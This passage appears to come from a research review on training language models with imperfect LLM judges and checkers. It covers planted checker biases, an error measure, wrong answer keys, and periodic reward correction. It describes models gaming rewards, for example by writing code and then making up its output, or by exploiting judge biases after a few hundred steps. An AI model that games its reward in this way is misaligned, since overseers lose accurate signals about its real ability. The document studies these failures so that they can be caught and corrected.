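Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied mistakes that LLM judges make naturally. The judges marked answers to medical, legal and financial questions against rubrics, and the researchers used these marks to train small models. Three stronger LLMs then scored the trained models. Models trained with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored, on average, 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each test. Gemma's marking cost 98.8% less than marking by the stronger LLMs.

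However, training with one weak judge left the smallest model well below its starting score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts also finished below its starting score, even though those verdicts agreed fairly well with those of the stronger LLMs.

The judges' errors were probably partly systematic, since LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. But the researchers did not examine which errors affected training or specifically test whether models learned to exploit them. If the training judge and the stronger LLMs shared a mistake, a model that learned to exploit it would appear to have improved in the final scores. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts from one strong LLM and found no errors, but its error rate could still be up to about 6%.

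In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The percentages in the table are from Gupta and Joshi.

| Planted error | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Rise to 85.6% |
| Random mistakes | Rise more slowly, usually to a similar level |
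| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rise more slowly, as the model first changes its format |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stop rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stop rising at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Fall to 0.6% |

"Certainly" was mostly harmless because the model put it in front of otherwise sound work, whereas "Python" led the model to write code and then make up its output, which was disastrous. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted nearly right answers on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

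Raters' preference for confidence is probably closer to the "Certainly" case, since a confident opening is easy to add and need not make an answer less accurate. Once every answer is assertive, training can still improve accuracy if raters notice errors in confident text. For example, if their ratings follow the rule with weights of 0.3 and 0.6, correct answers will score 0.9 and false ones 0.6. If confident text hides nearly all errors, the ratings will give the model almost nothing to learn from.

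For random errors, Gupta and Joshi give a simple measure of how much the model can learn:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

When J is positive, training improves the model, but more slowly than it would with error-free ratings. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, the model gets worse. In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, lay raters rejected 13% of low-accuracy answers and about 5% of the others, so J was about 0.08. Training on these ratings would still slowly improve accuracy if the raters' mistakes were random. If the model can learn to cause the mistakes, a positive J does not guarantee improvement.

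Wrong answer keys are another lasting error, because they reward the same wrong answer every time the question appears in training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on truly wrong labels did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Human annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a task of turning questions into database queries. Earlier work had reported good results from training on labels that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that some of those labels were right.

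Training can therefore work with an imperfect verifier if its errors are random or hard to exploit. This doesn't justify training on ratings that are consistently biased towards confidence, length or agreement.

### Limiting optimization and checking along the way

Stopping early can limit the damage from a bias, but developers may not know when to stop. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in an LLM judge. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another study, a weak judge marked medical answers against rubrics. As training went on, the share of newly credited items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

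Strict limits can also lower final accuracy. When the verifier's errors are random, a penalty for moving away from the original model can make training settle at a lower accuracy, which depends on how much the errors weaken the reward. Training for longer may not raise it.

A better approach is to check the model during training and change the reward when necessary. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to incomplete contracts, some of which the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement in their mathematical model, if each reward covers the attributes that matter most at that moment and optimization is slow enough for people to react. For example, with 2 units of effort on facts and 8 on polish, a little more effort on facts is worth twice as much as the same effort on polish,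 so the next reward should emphasize facts. The guarantee assumes that people know the true value of each attribute, but raters often don't know this about facts.

Egashira and colleagues tested a practical version by switching between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every 10 steps largely fixed the cases where accuracy had stopped rising too early. They had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. The model usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker, but combined it with correct working. Occasional expert checks might have a similar effect on a chatbot, although experts are less accurate than a perfect arithmetic checker.

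At a minimum, developers can keep a set of questions with known answers out of training and test the model on them regularly. If the reward rises while accuracy on these questions falls, they should stop training and change the reward.

### Choosing a judge and a treatment

In the table, "tested" means researchers trained a model this way and measured the result. "Inference" means the advice follows from the worked examples or evidence about how well people and LLMs judge the dimension.

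| Dimension | Who or what should judge it | Treatment in the reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Several ordinary raters, with comprehension tests for explanations | Average the scores and shrink them by their reliability | Inference |
| Warmth and tone | People who resemble the users | As for clarity, but stop before accuracy suffers | Inference |
| Endorsing the user's view | LLM judges or trained raters | Score separately from warmth, and penalize only unjustified agreement | Inference |
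| Relevance and completeness | An LLM judge with a rubric | Combine the rubric with an overall score | Tested by Weng and colleagues for writing and instructions |
| Exact instructions | A program | Add the share of checks passed | Tested by Weng and colleagues and Peng and colleagues |
| Support from a source | Raters or LLM judges who can see the source | Score separately from truth | Inference |
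| General facts | A check of specific claims, with evidence | Add the verdict to the preference score, with weights that suit their scales | Adding tested by Peng and colleagues on one small model; choice of weights is inference |
| Working code | Tests, including security tests by specialists | Reward passing, and inspect some of the programs that pass | Tests with random errors tested by Plesner and colleagues; inspection is inference |
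| Medical, legal and financial correctness | An LLM judge with a rubric, and experts for a sample | Correct any bias that the experts find, and repeat during training | Rubrics tested in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, but with LLMs giving the final scores; expert sampling is inference |
| Matters on which experts hold different standards | A written policy that states the chosen standard | Reward following the policy | Inference |
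| Length, confidence and number of citations | Automatic measurement | Subtract their effect on the ratings of equally accurate answers | Inference |
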